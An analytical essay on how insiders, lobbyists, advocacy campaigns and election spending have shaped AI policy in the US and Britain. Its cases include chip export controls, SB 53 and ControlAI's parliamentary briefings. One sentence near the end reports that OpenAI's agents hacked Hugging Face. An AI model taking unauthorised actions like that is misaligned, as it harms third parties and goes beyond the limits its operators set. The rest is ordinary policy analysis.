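In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) used American lobbying records from 1999 to 2008 to compare the value of connections and expertise. They treated lobbyists who had donated to a politician's campaign as connected to that politician, and lobbyists who worked on a narrow range of issues as experts. Clients paid 8–10% more for a contract when the team included someone with a relevant connection, but only 3–5% more when it included a relevant expert. On an average contract of $63,200, the premium for a connection was about $5,000 to $6,300. When they estimated what each lobbyist added individually, experts earned no premium.

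Lobbyists also tended to switch subjects when politicians they were connected to changed committees, for example from health to defence. Clients are unlikely to have hired them for their knowledge of a subject they had just taken up.

Both studies measure income, which is an imperfect guide to influence. Clients may pay more for connected lobbyists because such lobbyists are scarce, even if experts do more to change a law. Clients can also overpay because they, like everyone else, find it hard to tell whether a lobbyist made the difference.

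Bertrand and colleagues did find a sign that politicians want information. About 26% of the specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the opposing party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. A politician who only wanted favours would have no obvious reason to cross party lines more often for experts. But specialists from the opposing party made up less than 8% of the average politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59%. In theory, a politician learns most from two experts with opposite biases, because each can expose the other's exaggerations.

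### How often lobbying changes policy

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, measured changes in policy itself. To avoid studying only famous fights, they asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists which issue each had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates social workers could charge in nursing facilities, and they followed each one for four years.

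Policy had not changed on almost 70% of the issues after two years, or on about 60% after four. When it did change, the change was more often large than small. Money was a poor predictor of who won. The side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying budgets or campaign donations, won between 45% and 56% of the time, which is close to chance. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

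Money can still help. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that rich groups spend most when they expect a fight, and their opponents then spend more too. Allies also win or lose together, whether they are rich or poor. When drug companies and AIDS activists lobbied together for a programme to supply medicines, each company put in $5,000 and each activist group $500, and all of them won. The two sides had very unequal resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. Of these, the richer side won six of the seven where it defended existing policy, but only five of the twelve where it wanted change.

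Allies inside government mattered more. A policy change had an estimated 6% chance of happening within two years if the president's administration opposed it, and 24% otherwise. If the administration wanted a change, the chance that defenders of the existing policy could keep it in place fell from 88% to 29%. Some of this may be because presidents choose issues on which they can win. About 40% of the important advocates on these issues were government officials, and outside groups often worked with them. The outsiders did research and counted likely votes, while friendly legislators persuaded their colleagues.

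Advocates seldom transformed a debate with clever arguments. According to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), they changed how people framed only four of the issues studied. This is a reason to doubt that a scenario will change how policymakers in Washington think, although most of these debates were much older than the one about advanced AI, and their participants had more settled views.

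Other research suggests that organised interests have more influence. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts these results with those of Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined more than 2,000 policy questions and found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Both findings could be right. Two rich groups may cancel each other out in a particular dispute while the public has little say, and existing policy may already reflect what rich groups won years ago. Bombardini and Trebbi's review, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, still lists the effect of lobbying on policy among the field's main unresolved problems.

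### From CSET to the White House

If allies in government matter most, a research group might have more influence by having its staff take government jobs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, is the best-known example in AI policy. Several of its staff joined the Biden administration, which in October 2022 stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips.

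The controls also covered the machines that make such chips and, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains, the components needed to build those machines. They applied to factories outside the United States as well. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible for the controls, said at an event hosted by CNAS (2022), another think tank, that a Chinese company could no longer have such a chip made in Taiwan if the process used American technology.

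The following sequence is based on the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) reconstruction of how the administration reached this decision and on the public careers of those involved.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 2021 | CSET researchers propose export controls on chips and chip-making equipment |
| Early 2021 | CSET's director, Jason Matheny, becomes a senior White House technology adviser; Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan move from CSET to the National Security Council (NSC) |
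| Summer 2021 | The NSC's most senior members approve an internal technology strategy |
| Late 2021 | Officials have a first plan for the controls |
| July 2022 | Matheny leaves government to run RAND |
| August 2022 | China reacts angrily to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
| October 7, 2022 | The administration announces the controls |
| October 2023 | The administration tightens them |

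The former CSET researchers brought an argument as well as their contacts. The policy depended on their forecast that AI's abilities would grow rapidly with computing power, and that a small early restriction would therefore have large effects later. The Treasury replied that China would catch up anyway, and that America would have more leverage if China still relied on American chips. Research by CSET and a congressional commission on AI suggested that China would find it very hard to build the machines it needed to catch up. An outside group could have published the same research, but Chhabra's team could use it in meetings where the Treasury made its case.

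Even so, the insiders needed over a year and a half. The Pentagon and the State Department supported them, but the Commerce Department was more doubtful. Chipmakers fought the plan, and one NSC official called lobbying by companies such as Nvidia a "scorched-earth campaign". President Biden eventually sided with the NSC. Another official said China's response to Pelosi's visit "enabled us to pull the trigger", so the policy window mattered too.

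*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, alleged that longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, had quietly pressed the White House for years to be more aggressive towards China. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) went further and said there was every sign that CSET had carefully directed the controls.

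The record supports the weaker claim that officials took up the general idea of restricting chip-making equipment but changed important parts of what had been proposed. Matheny had urged Congress in 2020 to restrict this equipment together with America's allies. The eventual rule did target it, but the United States at first acted alone. The congressional commission had recommended staying at least two generations of chips ahead of China, but the administration decided to seek the largest lead it could get. No published draft shows officials copying CSET's words.

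It is also unclear what would have happened without CSET, though some chip controls would probably have come anyway. The first Trump administration had already acted against the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei, as Chhabra recalled in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, and the Pentagon had its own worries about China's army. The CSET alumni may well have made the controls earlier and broader, because they ran the team that identified where China was most vulnerable and how the government could legally act. Much of the evidence for this comes from interviews with former officials, who have reason to describe their own work as important.

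The next administration kept the controls but loosened them. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than those the 2022 rule had blocked. The decision gave Nvidia much of what it had argued for unsuccessfully under the previous administration.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

In October 2023, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. They also had to report very large computing clusters.

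Matheny had by then run RAND for more than a year. In March 2023 he had recommended to a Senate committee that companies report large training runs and computing clusters, and the order required both. RAND later confirmed that its staff had helped with the drafting. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for CSET because it combines a public proposal, a similar provision and RAND's own confirmation. However, the provision can't be clearly traced to RAND, because the government has not published drafts that show which words came from RAND, and other researchers had proposed similar reporting.

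Critics were most concerned about RAND's funding. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists RAND and CSET among the organisations and investors that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. RAND and CSET both received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. RAND answered that it provided research and analysis to policymakers, who made the decisions. That fairly describes most think tanks, but the public could not see RAND's advice while officials were drafting the order.

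The new administration revoked the order in January 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025). The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule for the reports but never finished it. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a similar reversal on mining. In 1997, a government lawyer limited how much land a mine could use for processing ore, and by the end of 1999 the industry had won only a single exemption from Congress. President George W. Bush's appointees then abolished the limit, and neither reversal needed a vote in Congress.

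### Fellows in government offices

Fellowships are an easier way to get specialists into government than waiting for an administration to hire them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays people who understand AI and other technologies to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress and their committees. A fellow may draft questions for a hearing or explain to a legislator why a definition in a bill would not work.

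Open Philanthropy has also funded Horizon, and critics object that donors with strong views about AI are in effect supplying the staff who write AI policy. Defenders reply that the offices choose and supervise the fellows, and that Congress has few technical staff of its own. Both points can be true, because an office that chooses its own fellow still depends on whoever selected the candidates.

No published evaluation appears to compare offices that received an AI fellow with similar offices that did not. The nearest evidence is Zelizer's experiment with a veterans' caucus. Colleagues see a fellow, like the caucus staffer, as one of their own and can ask her questions the same day, but AI is a far more contested subject than veterans' issues.

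A fair test of fellows' influence on policy would not be difficult. Programmes usually have more willing offices than fellows, so they could assign fellows at random among equally suitable offices. Researchers could then check whether the offices with fellows introduced more AI bills, asked better questions at hearings or changed more definitions. The number of former fellows who stay in government is no better a guide to that influence than lobbyists' income is.

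### What the companies bring

AI companies have more money for this work than the nonprofits do, and their spending has grown. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Meta reported about $24 million, much of it on subjects other than AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* also describes intense lobbying by technology companies in the states. The federal figures exclude election spending and conversations between executives and officials that the law does not count as lobbying.

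The clearest sign of what such access can do is an order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed in 2026. *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a draft leaked to Gizmodo, under which companies would voluntarily have given the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Trump called off an earlier signing that technology executives were due to attend. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had told him that the industry feared the order would harm innovation and help China.

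Trump later signed a revised order in private. CyberScoop reports that it cut the period to at most 30 days, ruled out any form of licensing, and gave companies significant influence over which models the programme would cover. This is better evidence of influence than exists for CSET or RAND, because the two versions can be compared and an objection is known to have been made between them. Lobbying may not have been the only cause of the changes, since Sacks and Trump may have disliked the draft for their own reasons. The companies also needed someone who could reach the president, just as the CSET researchers had needed posts at the NSC.

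There is a reasonable argument for letting companies help define the models a rule covers. Their engineers know which tests are informative, how long those tests take, and what an unreleased system can do. Officials who write a rule without this knowledge may demand a test that nobody can run, or miss the most dangerous systems. Even the NSC team, which was willing to fight Nvidia, used informal contacts with leading AI companies to assess the risks before it restricted chips.

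However, a company has little reason to volunteer the knowledge that would make a rule effective. The 2022 chip controls applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections, which it could legally sell. In 2023, the government closed this gap by limiting a chip's total performance and its performance per unit of area. Nvidia's engineers were among the people best placed to see the weakness in the first rule, but the company profited from it.

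Companies may also exaggerate what a rule will cost. Nvidia warned that the controls would do terrible damage to the American chip industry. The Carnegie Endowment considers those warnings dubious, since manufacturers could not make enough advanced chips to meet demand from customers elsewhere. Officials could reject the warnings because they had people who understood the chip market and did not work for a chipmaker.

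The theory that Bertrand and colleagues tested suggests how a government could use company expertise without relying on it. Officials can ask a company and one of its critics about the same draft, and let each challenge the other's claims. For a rule on testing AI models, the critic might be METR or a former employee. This works only if the critic knows enough to notice when the company exaggerates.

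## AI laws that followed outside campaigns

The CSET researchers shaped the chip controls after they had taken government posts. Other AI policies followed campaigns by people outside government. Most of these campaigners achieved something, but seldom what they had asked for. Some wanted a pause in AI training or a ban on superintelligence. Others wanted to protect state laws from Congress or to change who was elected to it.

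### The letters of 2023 and Britain's safety institute

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause. More than 30,000 people signed. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

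No company paused, but the British government changed direction. At the end of March it had proposed to regulate AI without a new law. On April 24 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the three companies on May 24, and two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety. In a speech on October 26 he quoted the one-sentence statement and announced the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models. At the Bletchley Park summit the following week, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

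Sunak's quotation is a citation, but it comes close to a stated reason because he used it to explain why he took the danger seriously. However, the taskforce received its funding five weeks before the statement appeared, and the company heads had already spoken to Sunak in person. ChatGPT had also made AI front-page news, and Sunak wanted Britain to become the home of AI safety regulation. The letters probably made it easier for him to talk about extinction in public, but no evidence shows that the summit or the institute depended on them.

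The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has become an important insider. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human control, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes this view to his conversations with the institute and with the leaders of AI companies, and mentions no campaign group. The institute had briefed him in a letter, which he asked it to publish. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute had found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

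The institute may be the largest effect of the 2023 letters so far, if they helped to create it. It can test unreleased models, and its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But AI companies still deal with it voluntarily. A parliamentary committee complained that the institute has no statutory power, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

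### How the safety framework became law

The outside proposal most fully written into law began as advice to companies. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, recommended that each AI company publish a "responsible scaling policy". The company would decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what protections each ability required. If a model gained one of these abilities before the protections were ready, the company would stop training or releasing it until they were.

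Anthropic published the first such policy that month and thanked METR's staff for their help. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. Governments encouraged the practice too. Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one.

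In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Californian state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make safety plans compulsory for AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its three official sponsors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it cautious support. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and thought it could give the public a false sense of security.

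Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to match their report, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| | METR's proposal, 2023 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
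| Name of the document | Responsible scaling policy | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The company sets thresholds in advance | The company describes its tests for "critical harm" | The company explains how it sets and checks thresholds |
| Publication | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| If protections are inadequate | Stop training or release | No release if the risk is unreasonable | The company follows its own framework |
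| Outside checks | Recommended | Yearly audit from 2026 | The company describes any use of outside assessors |

SB 53 kept the published document and its thresholds but dropped the duty to stop. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Each company still decides what to promise in its framework, so one that sets its thresholds very high could release almost anything without breaking the law. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of these developers.

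New York also weakened its bill before it became law. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to bring it close to SB 53. They gave up the ban and cut the largest fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than SB 53's, and created an office to oversee developers. Illinois has since passed a law that also relies on safety frameworks.

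The texts clearly show the main ideas passing from METR's proposal through the companies' policies into statute. The idea spread easily because the biggest developers were already writing frameworks by the time legislators took it up, so the law required little new of them. The developers had not accepted an outside limit on what they could release, and both governors removed it. SB 1047 may have helped by making its successor look moderate, but there is no way to test what would have happened in 2025 without it.

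METR's success here depended little on forecasting. Its proposal set out what companies should do if a dangerous ability appeared, so legislators could support the same text whether they expected such an ability in 2027 or 2050.

### The vote of 99 to 1

Congress can override state laws like these. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters pointed to more than a thousand AI bills in state legislatures and argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules.

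AI safety groups campaigned against the clause, but they were a small part of the opposition. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, asked Congress to drop it. Seventeen Republican governors made the same request because they wanted to keep their states' powers. Children's groups feared it would block laws on chatbots, and musicians feared it would block laws against copying their voices.

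In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On June 29 he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day because she thought technology companies could still use it to exploit children, artists and conservatives. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

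The margin makes the campaign look stronger than it was. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the clause's supporters lacked the votes to save it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The outcome had depended on a few undecided Republicans, who had been hearing from their own governors, from parents and, in Tennessee, from a music industry that had won a state law against voice cloning the year before. Blackburn's explanation of her decision supports crediting the children's groups and the musicians. For the groups worried about catastrophic risk, the public record contains only evidence of contact. They may have helped to bring the coalition together, but senators had enough reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk to vote the same way.

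Efforts to pre-empt state AI laws also continued after the vote. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court.

### Two attempts to brief a legislature

ControlAI asks to meet legislators, explains why superintelligence could cause human extinction, and then asks them to sign a statement. The British version of the statement describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. One ControlAI adviser briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third were MPs, and most of the others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

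*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures from more than 160 meetings. About three staff did this work, starting with no parliamentary contacts. Roughly half of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign agreed to sign. Members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the assessment, and they declare the conflict of interest.

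A comparison of ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain concluded that it was among the fastest. ControlAI gained 125 signatures in 16 months, or 7.8 a month. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained 246 in about 66 months, or 3.7 a month. But supporters of different campaigns were agreeing to very different things. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and a climate law followed within three and a half years. It had far more staff than ControlAI, more than a hundred allied organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. ControlAI has not yet won a law. Its Westminster signatories were split almost evenly between the two houses, so they included about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%.

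Some of the legislators who signed have since proposed emergency powers over AI. On March 18, 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that ControlAI helped draft the amendment and that 11 MPs backed it, but the government did not endorse it. Lord Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, later proposed a similar power in the Lords. The government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

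On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that Britain lacked the data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already made it illegal to train the models. A lawyer told Breese that the copyright claim overstated the law, because a developer who copied material without a licence would usually risk a lawsuit rather than a criminal charge.

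ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Its influence can be traced in the text as clearly as METR's can in SB 53, but backbenchers' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged this one unlikely to get much further than its second reading, due on November 13.

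The government has moved in ControlAI's direction but has not adopted its remedy. Burnham gave the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings, which the ControlAI supporter Luciana Berger called significant (Ahmed 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). On October 19, the government proposed its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill, intended to help it learn from AI incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In his November warning, Burnham called for an international agreement on human control and independent checks. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and, according to its *Campaign Statement*, presented it with a full draft bill. This shows that ControlAI had contact with the office, but Burnham himself credited the AI Security Institute, and he spoke days after a cyberattack,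 apparently aided by AI, had disrupted the welfare ministry.

Even the legislators who agree with ControlAI had other sources. A question in the Lords, recorded by the House of Lords Library, cited as its reason a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI that might evade human control. In February 2026 Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, called for a moratorium on superintelligence. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* mentions ControlAI among the groups that want a prohibition, but takes its evidence from MI5, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic's chief executive. ControlAI may have persuaded busy legislators to pay attention to warnings that carried more authority than its own.

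ControlAI also has far less access to ministers than the industry does. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI. This is consistent with a strategy aimed at backbenchers, but a government with a secure majority can usually ignore 46 MPs.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) briefed congressional offices in Washington until it ran out of money and closed in 2025. It wanted a licensing system for the most powerful models, with independent auditors and emergency powers. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power. A congressman CAIP had endorsed later sent AI companies a letter whose wording echoed its questionnaire for candidates. These are also textual evidence of influence, but they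 were reported by CAIP's own side and concern drafts and a letter, not statutes. A former staff member concluded that nobody really knew what CAIP had achieved.

The same former employee published an account of why CAIP closed. CAIP had hired too fast and put people in jobs that did not suit them, and two founding members left after disagreements over strategy. Funders also set a high standard for advocacy, because a clumsy campaign can turn an issue partisan or entrench a bad law, whereas a bad research paper mostly wastes money. By the former employee's count, less than 3% of the money for AI safety went to advocacy. The former employee lost a job for lack of funding and so has a reason to blame funders, but also reports that several people familiar with the decisions blamed CAIP's own mistakes.

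CAIP's director estimated that the average congressional aide had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A single meeting could use up all of that time, and the aide might then do nothing a donor could see. ControlAI asks legislators for a public signature, which donors can count. These signatures probably help ControlAI raise money, and they give legislators a position they may feel bound to defend later. They do not prove that ControlAI has changed more policy than CAIP did.

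### AI money in the 2026 elections

Besides changing legislators' views through briefings, outside groups can spend money on elections to change who holds office. In August 2025 the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates). It wanted light national rules in place of state laws.

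Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Fairshake's strategists had learned to run advertisements about whatever worried voters instead of about cryptocurrency. Leading the Future did the same when it attacked Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, for having worked at a company that served the immigration authorities.

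Supporters of regulation responded with Public First, a rival network led by two former members of Congress. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that the network's advocacy arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

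| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

The shares say little about which network spent its money better. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 40% chance (both invented figures). The expected number of winners would be

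40 × 95% + 8 × 40% = 41.2,

so 41 victories could mean that the money made no difference at all. In fact most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites WIRED. They included a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores in the Democratic primary, and he lost in June, although Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. The side with nearly twice as much money lost, so the race is poor evidence that money decides elections. Other legislators may still have concluded that writing an AI law was dangerous. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

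Leading the Future also lost some of its backing as a result of the victory. After protests from OpenAI's staff, Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million, and another major donor said he would give no more.

Public opinion favoured regulation before either network had spent much. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports a September 2025 Gallup finding that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The advertisements that began that December cannot have caused this, and they do not easily explain the Democratic landslide in November 2026 either. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, according to an Intercept analysis described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power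 in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also found that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections.

AI probably affected the vote. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, a figure that Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also cites. Two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. But voters can name several major factors, and a voter who dislikes AI may have chosen a party for other reasons. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres mattered to over half of voters but were not their most important issue. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, guesses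 that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing.

In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 48% of those who opposed data centres in their community planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party loyalty, ideology and demographics. This is consistent with opposition to data centres having changed votes, though people may also have adopted the view of the party they already supported.

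The survey also shows that the mood had little to do with fear of extinction. When asked why they opposed data centres, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 13% a general distrust of AI and its makers, and 10% utility bills. Voters approved nearly all of some 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A politician could keep a promise to act on that anger by moving a data centre to another county, which would not make any AI model safer.

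Public First may still have influenced who will write the next bills. It supported Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, and both won seats in the House. To find out whether its support was decisive, researchers would need to compare its candidates with similar ones it did not support. No such comparison has appeared, so the evidence so far shows only that Public First has had contact with policymakers.

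Leading the Future can also succeed without winning many races, since blocking a law is easier than passing one. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. The industry can block a law by keeping the support of enough of those Republicans. But a campaign contribution does not guarantee loyalty. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor, who then supported the state AI rules its funders opposed.

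### Whether the rules are any good

A successful campaign can still produce a bad law. Leading the Future's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the group wanted to protect consumers without ceding America's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". Companies also complain that each state's law brings new definitions and deadlines, and that start-ups can afford fewer lawyers than Google. Critics of SB 1047 argued that the bill would have discouraged people from publishing open models, because they cannot control what others do with the models.

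The case against SB 1047 was fairly strong. Its thresholds would have missed a cheap model that had become as capable as an expensive one, and Leicht counted them as a failure of foresight for that reason. The case against SB 53 is weaker. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which already published frameworks. These companies kept releasing new models throughout 2026. New York also copied much of California's text, which reduced the patchwork of state laws that the industry feared.

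The proposed British ban has a different weakness, which is that developers could find it very hard to know before training a model whether the ban would cover it. According to Mondaq, Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or get round human authorities. The bill tries to deal with this difficulty by having the ingredients of such systems monitored and restricted, which would give ministers wide discretion over ordinary research. A British off switch would also not affect models running in American data centres. Those who think the ban premature can fairly say that nobody yet knows how to define what it should prohibit. Its supporters can reply that if the government waits for a clear definition, a company may build such a system before there is one.

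Other critics think the campaigns have chosen the wrong problem. Breese describes British legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing harm AI already causes, such as damage to mental health. Parliament has limited time, so a debate about extinction can displace one about chatbots. In the pre-emption fight, though, the two groups helped each other, because people worried about children supplied votes that those worried about extinction lacked.

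Many safety advocates, by contrast, consider the laws too weak. SB 53 was in force in July 2026 and did not prevent OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face. The law was meant to make companies publish a plan and follow it, not to control how they run their tests.

### What the famous campaigns leave out

Each campaign that changed a policy had help from someone already in power who wanted much the same thing. Sunak wanted a summit, Wiener wanted a bill and Blackburn wanted to protect her state's laws. In Britain, Sobel wanted a ban but did not control the government's agenda, and ControlAI has had to settle for smaller shifts in policy. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that allies in government matter more than money.

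The campaigns were also most successful when they asked for least. A call for a pause was followed by the creation of a testing institute, and a duty to stop became a duty to publish. The defenders of state laws got everything they wanted, but they were only asking the Senate to leave existing policy alone. The campaigners warned that AI could become dangerous, but few needed to say when, so forecasts played only a small part.

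These patterns may be misleading, because people mostly hear about campaigns that succeed or fail spectacularly. In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns for AI rules, 10 succeed. Nine of the 10 successes become famous, but only nine of the 90 failures do. Someone who studies only the famous campaigns will find that half of them succeeded, although the success rate across all 100 is one in ten.

The same selection can make a common tactic look like the cause of success. If all 100 campaigns began with an open letter, every success and every failure would have followed one. Late in 2025, another large coalition published a call to prohibit superintelligence. By October 2026, Breese notes, no country had a law specifically about superintelligence. An account that included the 2023 letters but omitted this one would make letters look far more powerful than they are.

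The famous cases also leave out insiders' quiet successes, so they probably exaggerate the share of policy that public campaigns produce. Even CAIP is an unusual failure, because it published a candid account of its mistakes and most organisations that close do not.

Researchers could avoid much of this by starting from bills instead of campaigns. State legislatures considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and a random sample of a hundred would include many little-known ones. For each bill, researchers could record which groups supported it, whose wording it used, and whether it passed. That would give a much better idea of how often outside campaigns fail, and whether METR's framework was typical or unusually lucky.

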